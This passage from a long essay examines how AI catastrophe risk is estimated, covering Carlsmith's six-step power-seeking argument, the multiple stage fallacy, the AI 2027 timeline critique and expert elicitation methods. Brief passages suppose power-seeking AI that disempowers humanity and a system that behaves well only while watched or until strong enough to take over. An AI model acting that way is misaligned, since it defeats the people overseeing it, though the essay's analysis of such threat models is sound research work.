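Narayanan and Kapoor share some of this impatience. They describe experts turning vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears, and they want to "cut the charade of quantification". They disagree with the 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction but admire its bluntness. Some people who worry about AI also want to drop p(doom), because it puts people off. Most people find both explicit probabilities and human extinction by AI strange, and combining the two makes each harder to accept. In September 2026, a post with a percentage in it alarmed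 a great many people, which is some evidence against this. But Coxon's "gambling with our lives" had no percentage and spread at least as widely.

Harford asks what the forecasts are for. People make predictions as small talk, to attract attention or to build a reputation, and only sometimes to help with a decision. Even then, an accurate number may not help. He retells a story from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden about a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The company gave too little thought to whether that power would come from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles, so the forecast could have been exactly right and still useless. Similarly, a government that knew the correct p(doom) would still not know which systems to worry about or what to do about them.

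The story is a better argument against asking only one question than against using numbers. The company could have forecast the mainframe's share of all computing, and a low figure would have been a useful warning. Harford's point about process is harder to answer. He thinks forecasting is often valuable because it makes experts and decision-makers think through the possibilities together, and someone who only reads the percentage gets none of that benefit.

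### Scenarios, conditions and smaller harms

Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. The answer reveals much more about a person's beliefs than a percentage does. Someone who says "nothing" and someone who says "a worldwide halt" disagree about how the danger arises. But commenters on his post disagreed about what he was asking. One wanted to know who would carry out the policy, and another asked whether "prevent" meant leaving a 50%, 10%, 1% or 0% chance of extinction. A third suggested aiming for a risk no higher than that of nuclear war. Any precise version of the question has to include a probability.

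Scenarios are another substitute. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes four courses that AI development and government responses might take, and lists the research questions that matter in each. A scenario can show how one event would lead to another, and people can check it if it includes dates. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a detailed story about AI progress whose authors tried to describe the most likely course of events.

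The drawback of scenarios is that adding detail makes them more convincing but less probable. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence has a chance of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A policymaker who receives four vivid scenarios without probabilities may treat them as equally likely, or plan for the most frightening one.

Conditional statements are closer to what policy needs. A reader's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay explains why they matter more for AI than for asteroids. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact if nobody acts, then ask how much a deflection mission would help. AI has no natural equivalent of "if nobody acts", because people are building the technology and companies try to make it controllable as part of making it useful. An unconditional p(doom) therefore includes a guess about everyone's future efforts.

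The condition needs careful wording. Alexander warns that "if X happens, how probable is Y?" is a different question from "would X cause Y?" Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI may turn out to be either alarming or tame, and that governments are more likely to ban superintelligence if it looks alarming:

| How AI turns out | Chance of this | Chance of a ban | Catastrophe without a ban | Catastrophe with a ban |
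|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 20% | 80% | 30% | 15% |
| Tame | 80% | 10% | 2% | 1% |

The ban halves the risk in both rows. But most bans happen when AI is alarming, so the probability of catastrophe if there is a ban is

(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.01) ÷ 0.24 = 10.3%

and without one it is

(0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.02) ÷ 0.76 = 3.5%

An honest forecaster could publish both figures, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the ban triples the danger. A legislator needs to know that the risk is 3.8% if governments impose a ban regardless of how AI turns out, and 7.6% if they never impose one.

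AI forecasters might eventually produce such estimates, because they can work through hundreds of combinations of circumstances without tiring. At present they are weaker on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and they did significantly worse on them when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year before Alexander wrote. The institute is now studying the problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

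The Forecasting Research Institute's AIRO dashboard already includes some conditional forecasts. The institute asked the four AI models to assume that the best AI system in March 2027 would score higher on a capabilities index than they expected, at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts. Their estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 then rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%. Readers can see from this how much one piece of news should matter, which they can't see from the 0.47% alone.

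AIRO also forecasts the smaller harms that Harford would like people to watch. One of its thresholds is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage. This treats each death as equivalent to $2.2 million, so a forecast at that threshold may be mostly about money. The main weakness of watching smaller harms instead is that they may have different causes than large ones. Frequent accidents with careless AI agents would provide evidence about bigger accidents of the same type, but little about a superintelligence that behaved well until it was strong enough to take over.

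### Choosing without a number

One commenter on Yudkowsky's thread thought it would be "crazy" never to give an overall estimate when discussing the risk of an AI takeover. People who refuse to state a probability still have to support or oppose policies, and those choices depend on how large they think the risk is.

However, the choices imply only a range of probabilities rather than a single headline number. The law described earlier, which would cost $5,000 a person and halve the risk of everyone dying, is worth passing if that risk is at least 0.1%. If it cost $50,000 a person, the risk would have to be at least 1%, and if it cost $50, only 0.001%. Someone who would support the law at $5,000 but not at $50,000 is acting as if the risk were between 0.1% and 1%. They may have no more exact estimate, and these decisions don't require one. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for policies that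 suit a range of estimates makes sense for the same reason, provided they say which range.

Vaden Masrani rejects even this much calculation. His essay *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* recommends proposing several courses of action, criticising each and choosing whichever survives, with more rounds of criticism for more important decisions. Juries and engineers often work roughly this way, and it keeps attention on the reasons. But one obvious criticism of an expensive safety law is that the danger is too small to justify the cost. Anyone who makes or answers that criticism is judging a probability in words, and others can fairly ask what probability they mean.

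## Does writing out a model improve the estimate?

Publishing every step of a calculation makes it easier to check, but the result may be no more accurate than a guess. The best-known step-by-step estimate for AI is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%.

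He was concerned with systems that make plans and carry them out, understand the world well enough to work out what power over people would let them do, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, persuasion or military strategy. The table paraphrases his argument. Each probability is conditional on everything in the rows above it having happened.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
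|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
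| 5. The problem grows until roughly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The last step allows for a small chance that the future would go well without people in charge. If any permanent and severe loss of human control counts as an existential catastrophe, that step has a probability of 100% and the result is 5.4%.

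Carlsmith gave reasons for each number. He chose 40% for the alignment step partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before anyone deployed a system. He chose 40% for the disempowerment step because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is very far from the loss of all human power. He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the inputs, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

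In a chain like this, doubling any input doubles the result. But no input can exceed 100%, so the low ones have the most room to rise:

| Input raised to 100% | Result |
|---|---|
| Possible and affordable by 2070 (from 65%) | 7.9% |
| Strong incentives (from 80%) | 6.4% |
| Alignment is much harder (from 40%) | 12.8% |
| Damage over $1 trillion (from 65%) | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment (from 40%) | 12.8% |
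| Existential catastrophe (from 95%) | 5.4% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he did not say which inputs had changed. If only one changed, either the alignment step or the disempowerment step must have risen from 40% to at least 78%. The new figure is therefore much more like a headline number than the 5% it replaced, although both came from the same person and report.

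Readers can also update the model. Someone who now thinks people will almost certainly be able to build such systems by 2070 gets 7.9% if they change nothing else, but they probably should change other inputs too. If the systems arrive decades before 2070, researchers will have had less time to solve alignment, and there will be more time before that date for something to go wrong.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

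Open Philanthropy published reviews of the report by 12 people, whose overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The highest came from Nate Soares and the lowest from the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave 0.1% for the alignment step and 0.5% for disempowerment.

The median of the reviewers' 12 overall estimates is about 3%, but *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reports a reviewers' median of 9.15%. The higher figure probably comes from taking the median answer to each of the six steps and then multiplying, which gives about 9% because it hides the low answer that most reviewers gave to at least one step. Daniel Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall, so he must have been counting something that the six steps leave out.

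In 2023 Good Judgment put the same questions to superforecasters. Their combined answers differ from Carlsmith's in an informative way:

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment is much harder | 40% | 58% |
| Damage over $1 trillion | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
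| Overall | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people would build dangerous systems, but they were much less worried about what would happen next. Someone who saw only the final estimates, 5% from Carlsmith and 1% from the superforecasters, might have guessed that the superforecasters doubted such systems would be built. This is good evidence that writing out the steps helps people find where they disagree. It did not settle the disagreement, since Carlsmith read the superforecasters' reasons and barely changed his mind. The superforecasters' numbers are also not quite consistent, because their answers to the six steps multiply to 0.2%, not 1%.

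### How the number of steps can distort the result

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of surviving each, which comes to 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that Trump had passed the first four by late March 2016. With two stages left, Silver's method would have given him a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 75%. Trump's early wins were evidence that he was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so his chances of surviving the later stages should have been put much higher than 50%.

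The multiple stage fallacy is the mistake of splitting an event into many stages, giving each a middling probability and trusting the small product. It happens partly because people find it hard to imagine how much they would have learned by the time they reached a late stage. Suppose there is an even chance that governments and AI companies are careless. Each of four safeguards has a 90% chance of failing if they are careless and a 10% chance if they are careful. Each safeguard taken alone then has a 50% chance of failing, and someone who multiplies those figures gets

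0.5⁴ = 6.25%

for the failure of all four. The right answer is

0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ = 32.8%

because the first failure is a strong sign of carelessness. Multiplication gives the same answer if the forecaster takes account of this and uses 50%, 82%, 89% and 90%. The error is therefore in the inputs, but a long list of steps gives people more chances to make it.

Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, suspected that this had happened to Carlsmith. A person who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about every step will drift towards 1 in 64 (1.6%) with six steps and 1 in 8 (12.5%) with three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares's own quick guesses gave 77% with three steps and 69% with six.

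Carlsmith's three-step version uses 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%, almost the same as before. This suggests that the number of steps did not distort his estimate much, but the test is weak because he was used to the longer version and tried to keep his answers consistent.

Soares also objected to Carlsmith's choice of which outcome to split into steps. He gave the example, without endorsing its numbers, of someone who thinks survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares wanted people to write out the steps to survival as well as the steps to catastrophe, and explain any conflict between the results. That seems a good rule for anyone who publishes a model, because it exposes a bias that changing one input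 at a time would miss.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, in which someone makes an event look probable by listing many ways it could happen. Ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 10% chance, give a 65% chance that at least one occurs. If the true chance of each is 2%, the combined chance is 18%.

A single chain of steps also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith acknowledged that his result was a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two. He also left out catastrophes in which people misuse AI that works as intended.

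People are bad at noticing when a list of causes is incomplete. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. Those who saw the full diagram gave an 8% chance to causes that were not on it. Others saw a version that left out the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, to which the first group had given 39% in total. The second group should therefore have given about 47% to unlisted causes, but they gave 14%. A reader of a published AI model may likewise argue over the listed steps and give too little thought to paths to catastrophe that the model leaves out.

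### What a single figure for each step conceals

Small errors in a model's inputs can add up to a large error in its result. If a model multiplies six inputs, and each is randomly too high or too low by a factor of two, the result will typically be wrong by a factor of about 5.5. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous physicist titotal gives this as one reason why estimates of extinction risk differ by orders of magnitude, and concludes that such estimates confuse people more than they inform them. But a forecaster who guesses the result directly could be just as wrong, and readers would find it harder to see why.

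*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* tried to measure the spread using a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, who answered a version of Carlsmith's questions. Their estimates assumed that somebody would invent artificial general intelligence and had no deadline, so the results are not comparable with his 5%. Multiplying the respondents' average answers gives an 18.7% chance that an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe. Each of the essay's 5,000 simulations randomly picks one person's answer to each question and multiplies the answers. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were at least 50%. The essay's headline figure is 1.6%.

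One low answer in a chain keeps the product low, because later steps can't raise it. If four steps have probabilities of 60% and the next has 10%, the product is 1.3%, and even a final step of 100% leaves it there. Many of the simulations happened to include at least one very low answer, which is why so many results were small.

However, the 1.6% also depends on the choice of average. It is the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, a forecaster converts each of the n probabilities to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. One critic put the ordinary mean of the simulated results at 9.65%, about six times as high.

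Suppose that two equally credible theories imply risks of 1% and 49%. The ordinary mean is 25%. The odds are 0.0101 and 0.961, so the geometric method gives

√(0.0101 × 0.961) = 0.0985

which is a probability of 9.0%. Across many cases like this, the disaster would happen 25% of the time, and an insurer who charged for a 9% risk would lose money. A person who is uncertain which theory is true should therefore use the ordinary mean when deciding what to do.

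The geometric mean is easier to justify when several well-informed people forecast the same event. It gives about the same weight to the difference between 0.1% and 1% as to the difference between 50% and 91%, because both are roughly tenfold changes in the odds. The first difference barely affects an ordinary mean. But most of the 5,000 results combined one person's view of alignment with another person's view of whether society could contain a dangerous system, so they were not anyone's forecast.

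Mixing answers in this way also removes the correlation between each respondent's answers. If one respondent gives 20% to each of two steps and another gives 80% to each, their own products are 4% and 64%, with a mean of 34%. Mixing their answers gives four possible products of 4%, 16%, 16% and 64%, with a mean of 25%. People who expect alignment to be hard may also expect AI to be hard to contain, in which case the simulations understate the mean.

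The essay's advice to look at the whole distribution doesn't depend on this dispute. A 10% risk might mean that every credible theory gives about 10%, or that one theory in five gives 50% and the others give almost nothing. Research that could identify the right theory would be far more useful in the second case. The essay therefore recommends studying whether people could contain a misaligned system, because answers to that question best distinguished its low-risk results from its high-risk ones.

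### When the argument itself may be wrong

A model gives the probability of an event only if the model is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write this as

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. P(X | A) is the figure in the published report. The other terms are the chance that the argument is sound or flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed.

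In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The total is then

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

or just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in top journals do.

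They say the correction matters little when the original estimate is moderately high, because it may only change 10% to 10.001%. That is true if the argument is almost certainly sound. Nobody can be so confident about a six-step forecast of technology and politics up to 2070. Suppose a reader thinks Carlsmith's argument has a 60% chance of being sound. If the risk is 1% when the argument fails, the total is

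0.05 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.4 = 3.4%

and if the risk is 20% when it fails, the total is

0.05 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.4 = 11%

Most of the 11% comes from outside the model, and no sensitivity analysis of the six inputs would reveal it.

Very low estimates are even more sensitive to the chance that the argument behind them is wrong. If Thorstad's reasoning has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the risk is 1% in that case, the total risk is about 0.1%, or 5,000 times his 0.00002%. His figure could still be the right answer to Carlsmith's six questions, but anyone who uses it as the actual risk has to be extraordinarily sure of the argument.

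Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail in its background theory, in the model that applies the theory to a case, or in its calculations. Publishing the working helps most with the calculations. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real use, and a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found mistakes in about 11% of statistical results. Any careful reader can find mistakes like these once the working is public. Finding a bad model takes someone who knows the subject, and everyone in the field may miss a mistaken theory.

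### What outside scrutiny has achieved

Experiments offer limited support for breaking an estimate into parts. In 1994 Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong reported tests in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Splitting an estimate into factors and multiplying them improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very uncertain about it. On other problems it often made the answers worse. The risk of AI catastrophe is very uncertain, but the method works best when people know more about the parts than about the whole. People may know no more about whether society could contain a superintelligence than about the overall risk.

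Nuclear power is a better test of what happens when experts publish a large risk model. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission released the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), directed by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. His team traced what might follow from an initial failure, such as a broken pipe, and worked backwards from each safety system's failure to the parts that could have caused it. They combined the failure rates and estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

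Critics disputed the result, and the commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In 1978 the Lewis group reported that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that their margins of error were greatly understated. The group found the study very hard to follow, but still thought the method was sound and wanted regulators to use it more. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, which had presented the risks to the public.

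Two months later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and the Lewis group had complained that regulators were giving them too little attention. The model's steps were therefore a useful guide to what needed fixing, even though experts could not support its headline figure. The Lewis review showed that this figure was much less certain than the public had been told, though it did not produce a better one. Finding this out took a panel of specialists, so publishing a long technical document was not enough by itself.

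A more recent dispute concerns the timeline model for *AI 2027*, a detailed story about AI progress. The model, whose code was published, forecast when AI would surpass the best human programmers. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) examined the roughly 300 lines of code and found problems with the model's assumptions and structure.

Much of the criticism concerned a curve for the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. On this curve each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time. All the doublings that could ever happen, however many there are, then fit into

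6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months

so AI can do tasks of unlimited length within five years. The starting point hardly matters. An AI system that begins with one-hour tasks reaches tasks of a working month (167 hours) after about 32 months. One that begins with one-second tasks gets there after about 52 months. The second system starts out 3,600 times less capable by this measure but arrives only 20 months later. With a steady doubling time of six months, it would be 71 months behind. A reader who saw only the forecast date could not know that the choice of curve was doing so much of the work.

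Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, checked the critique for errors before titotal published it. He had released an updated model on 8 June 2025, 11 days before the critique appeared. titotal thought the update addressed some of the objections but not most of them. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a rebuilt model, which forecast the full automation of coding a few years later than the original had.

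Public code did not guarantee that readers would find the problems. *The practical value of flawed models* describes another outsider who found the curve suspicious and so ran the model with almost no chance of accelerating growth, but who missed several faults that titotal later found. People also disagreed about what counts as a fault. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of titotal's work but argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

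A badly justified model can still give a useful forecast. Todd reckons that the timeline in *AI 2027* was only somewhat too fast. Scrutiny showed that the model's justification was weaker than it looked, but the accuracy of its dates could only be checked against later events.

### Which inputs people can measure

Engineers call the method behind WASH-1400 probabilistic risk assessment. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for AI developers and regulators. Assessors start with an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, then trace how each could lead to harm in society. They record their evidence and assumptions in a workbook, which combines the results into a report card.

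The main difficulty is that nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, as engineers can divide a power station into generators, pumps and switches. An AI system may also develop new ways to fail that nobody included in the analysis. Wisakanto and colleagues compare this to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They therefore ask for broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities.

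Ranges reflect uncertainty better than exact figures, but they widen quickly when steps are combined. If each of three steps has a probability between 1% and 10%, the product could be anywhere from 0.0001% to 0.1%. A range that wide may be enough to decide which danger to study first, but would rarely be enough to justify an expensive law.

The models differ in how much of their input comes from measurement:

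| Model | Measured inputs | Judged inputs |
|---|---|---|
| WASH-1400 | Failure rates of many reactor parts | Much of the human error, failures with a shared cause |
| Carlsmith | None directly | All six probabilities |
| *AI 2027* timelines model | Length of tasks that AI systems had completed | Whether progress would speed up, how far test results apply to real work |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Test results, inspection of a model's internals, experience with similar systems | Routes from a capability to harm in society, likelihood of new kinds of failure |

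Some inputs that are now set by judgement could become partly measurable. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) pairs Carlsmith's steps with narrower claims, such as that some AI systems will be able to tell whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can already test for this. A positive result would not give a probability for the alignment step, but it would be a reason to raise that probability, because a system that recognises a test could behave well only while people are watching.

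Measurements of this kind cover the early steps much better than the late ones. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the danger as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control, but they note that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so nobody can yet calculate the gap. They also warn that multiplying the same few factors for every kind of catastrophe would hide important differences. For example, a terrorist could do great harm with an AI system that has little autonomy, but a model that multiplied by autonomy would understate that danger.

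## What formal methods for expert judgement can and cannot check

When an input can't be measured, someone has to estimate it, and engineers, doctors and regulators have worked for decades on how to collect such judgements. An elicitation protocol is a set procedure for drawing probabilities from experts, recording their reasons and combining their answers. Experts who follow one have to write out less than they would for an explicit model, but do more than they would for a survey. Protocols are therefore a possible compromise between people who want forecasters to show their models and people who want to let forecasters use their own judgement freely.

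### Delphi, SHELF, IDEA and SSHAC

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described the Delphi method in 1963. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists its core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Each expert first answers alone and gives reasons. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and each expert may revise their answer. Anonymity stops a famous professor from swaying the others by reputation, and reading the reasons helps those who misunderstood the question. But some experts may move towards the middle because they dislike standing out, so a narrower spread in the last round doesn't show that the answers have become more accurate.

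The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) brings the experts together in a meeting. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, describe the steps:

1. A facilitator trains the experts in probability and gives them a practice problem.
2. The experts declare their vested interests, their expertise and the evidence they are using.
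3. Each expert privately writes down a minimum, a maximum, a median and two quartiles for the unknown quantity.
4. The facilitator fits a curve to each set of answers and shows them to the group, which discusses the differences.
5. The group agrees on one distribution, and the facilitator tells them what it implies so that they can correct it.

Experts who still disagree at the last step can keep their own opinions. They only have to agree on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the whole discussion. This makes agreement easier, but the result is the opinion of a hypothetical observer, so readers can't tell how far apart the experts were unless the organisers also publish each expert's private judgement.

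IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts study the material and make a first estimate alone, discuss the results, then make a second estimate alone. They do not have to agree, and the organisers combine their answers. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous language, encourage critical thinking and share evidence. In that study, cybersecurity experts saw the hardest hacking task that an imaginary AI model could solve, then estimated the probability that a criminal group using the model would succeed in developing and deploying malware.

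Researchers have also used IDEA to estimate values for the steps of larger models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) directs the discussion towards the inputs on which experts disagree most. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine experts gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lay between the two limits. One ransomware model had ten risk factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates. A protocol can produce numbers for every step of an argument, but it takes a lot of work even for one type of cyberattack.

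The most demanding process comes from earthquake research. In the 1980s, two large studies gave very different estimates of the earthquake hazard at the same nuclear sites in the eastern United States. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and the electricity industry's research institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). In 1997 the committee reported that many of the main pitfalls lay in how analysts ran such studies, and it set out a process with four levels of effort.

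At the third SSHAC level, a team of evaluators holds three workshops. The first covers the important issues and the available data, the second has scientists argue for rival models, and at the third the team presents its preliminary model for criticism. The evaluators have to represent the full range of technically defensible interpretations, including ones they don't favour, and justify the weight they give to each. A separate panel follows the project from the start and reviews both the science and the process, and the team documents its decisions in detail. This procedure is close to the fifth level of disclosure, a recomputable model, but adds reviewers who can object before the team has finished. A SSHAC panel for AI catastrophe would have much less to review than one for earthquakes, where seismologists have records of many past events and a good understanding of how the ground shakes.

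### Cooke's classical model

The risk analyst Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988 that experts should first take a test. In Cooke's classical model, experts answer questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each unknown quantity, an expert gives three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below, respectively.

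The three values divide the scale into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With 20 test questions, the expected numbers are 1, 9, 9 and 1. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula for comparing these with what happened. If *n* true values fall in a range where *e* were expected, the mismatch is

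*T* = 2 × the sum of *n* × ln(*n*/*e*) over the four ranges

Suppose that three invented experts, Nora, Omar and Petra, take the test, and that the numbers for Nora are 2, 8, 9 and 1. Her mismatch is

2 × (2 ln(2/1) + 8 ln(8/9) + 9 ln(9/9) + 1 ln(1/1)) = 0.89

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. The chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom gives Nora a score of 0.83. Petra is far too confident, with 11 of the 20 true values falling outside her 90% ranges when only two should, and her score is 0.000014.

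An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores information, which is higher when the ranges are narrow. Suppose one question asks how many cyberattacks of a certain kind companies will report next year. Nora answers 10, 40 and 70, Omar answers 50, 65 and 80, and Petra answers 90, 100 and 110. The true number turns out to be 62. All of these lie between 10 and 110, and the method adds a tenth of that distance at each end, so the scale runs from 0 to 120. If *p* is the probability that an expert gives to a range and *r* is the share of the scale that it covers, the information score is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*r*). Omar's four ranges are 50, 15, 15 and 40 units wide, so his score is

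0.05 ln(0.05/0.417) + 2 × 0.45 ln(0.45/0.125) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.333) = 0.95

The score that counts is the average over all the test questions. To keep the example short, suppose that each expert's average equals their score on this question. Each expert's weight is then proportional to calibration multiplied by information:

| Expert | True values in the four ranges | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
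|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 77% |
| Omar | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 23% |
| Petra | 6, 5, 4, 5 | 0.000014 | 1.36 | 0.00002 | 0.004% |

Calibration outweighs information because it can vary by a factor of thousands, while information usually varies by a factor of about three. Petra therefore can't make up for her errors by being precise.

The last step is a cut-off, below which an expert's weight becomes zero. The organisers try different cut-offs, treat each resulting combination as if it were another expert, score it on the test questions and keep the best. Suppose the best one excludes only Petra. If Nora, Omar and Petra give 1%, 5% and 30% for the probability that AI will kill at least a million people by 2035, the combined estimate is

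0.77 × 1% + 0.23 × 5% = 1.9%

Equal weights would give 12%. If Nora had said 30% and Petra 1%, the combined estimate would be 24%. The answers to 20 questions on other subjects would therefore have changed the panel's estimate more than tenfold, which is reasonable only if those answers show who is better at judging AI catastrophe.

### Whether performance weights work

Real experts differ about as much as the invented ones. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a study in which nine specialists estimated the damage that invasive species do in the Great Lakes. The best calibration score was 0.45 and the worst was less than a hundred-millionth. Two of the nine received all the weight, and their combined answers scored 0.93 for calibration, against 0.04 for an equal-weighted combination of all nine. The two combinations gave similar median estimates of the damage. Across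 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, only 87 of about 320 experts scored above 0.05 for calibration. This is a good reason not to treat professional standing as proof that someone's probabilities are reliable.

It is harder to show that the weights improve the final answer. Cooke's method scored higher than equal weights in 44 of an early set of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison used the same questions and scoring formula that had determined the weights.

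In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked how well the method performs on questions that weren't used to set the weights, and whether it rewards experts for reporting their beliefs honestly. Clemen removed one test question at a time, calculated the weights from the rest and checked the combined forecast against the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur about 21% of the time. Other researchers later applied this check to more studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights in a set of 28, but no significant advantage in a set of 40.

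In a reply, Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue Clemen had raised. Cooke also objects that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Colson and Cooke (2017) use a coin to explain why in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, the experts deserve equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. If an analyst removes one of the tails, the other nine tosses favour the first expert by 4 to 1, so the combined forecast for tails falls to 32%. Each removal shifts the weights away from the outcome the analyst is about to check.

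Colson and Cooke instead calculated the weights from 80% of the test questions and checked them on the other 20%, averaging over every way of dividing the questions. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. They scored higher because their ranges were narrower. On the held-out questions, their information score was about twice that of equal weights, but their calibration score was only about three-quarters as high. A water company planning a reservoir might accept that trade-off, but it is less attractive for AI catastrophe, where critics already complain that the numbers look more precise than they are. Most of the studies also had only ten test questions, which left two for each check.

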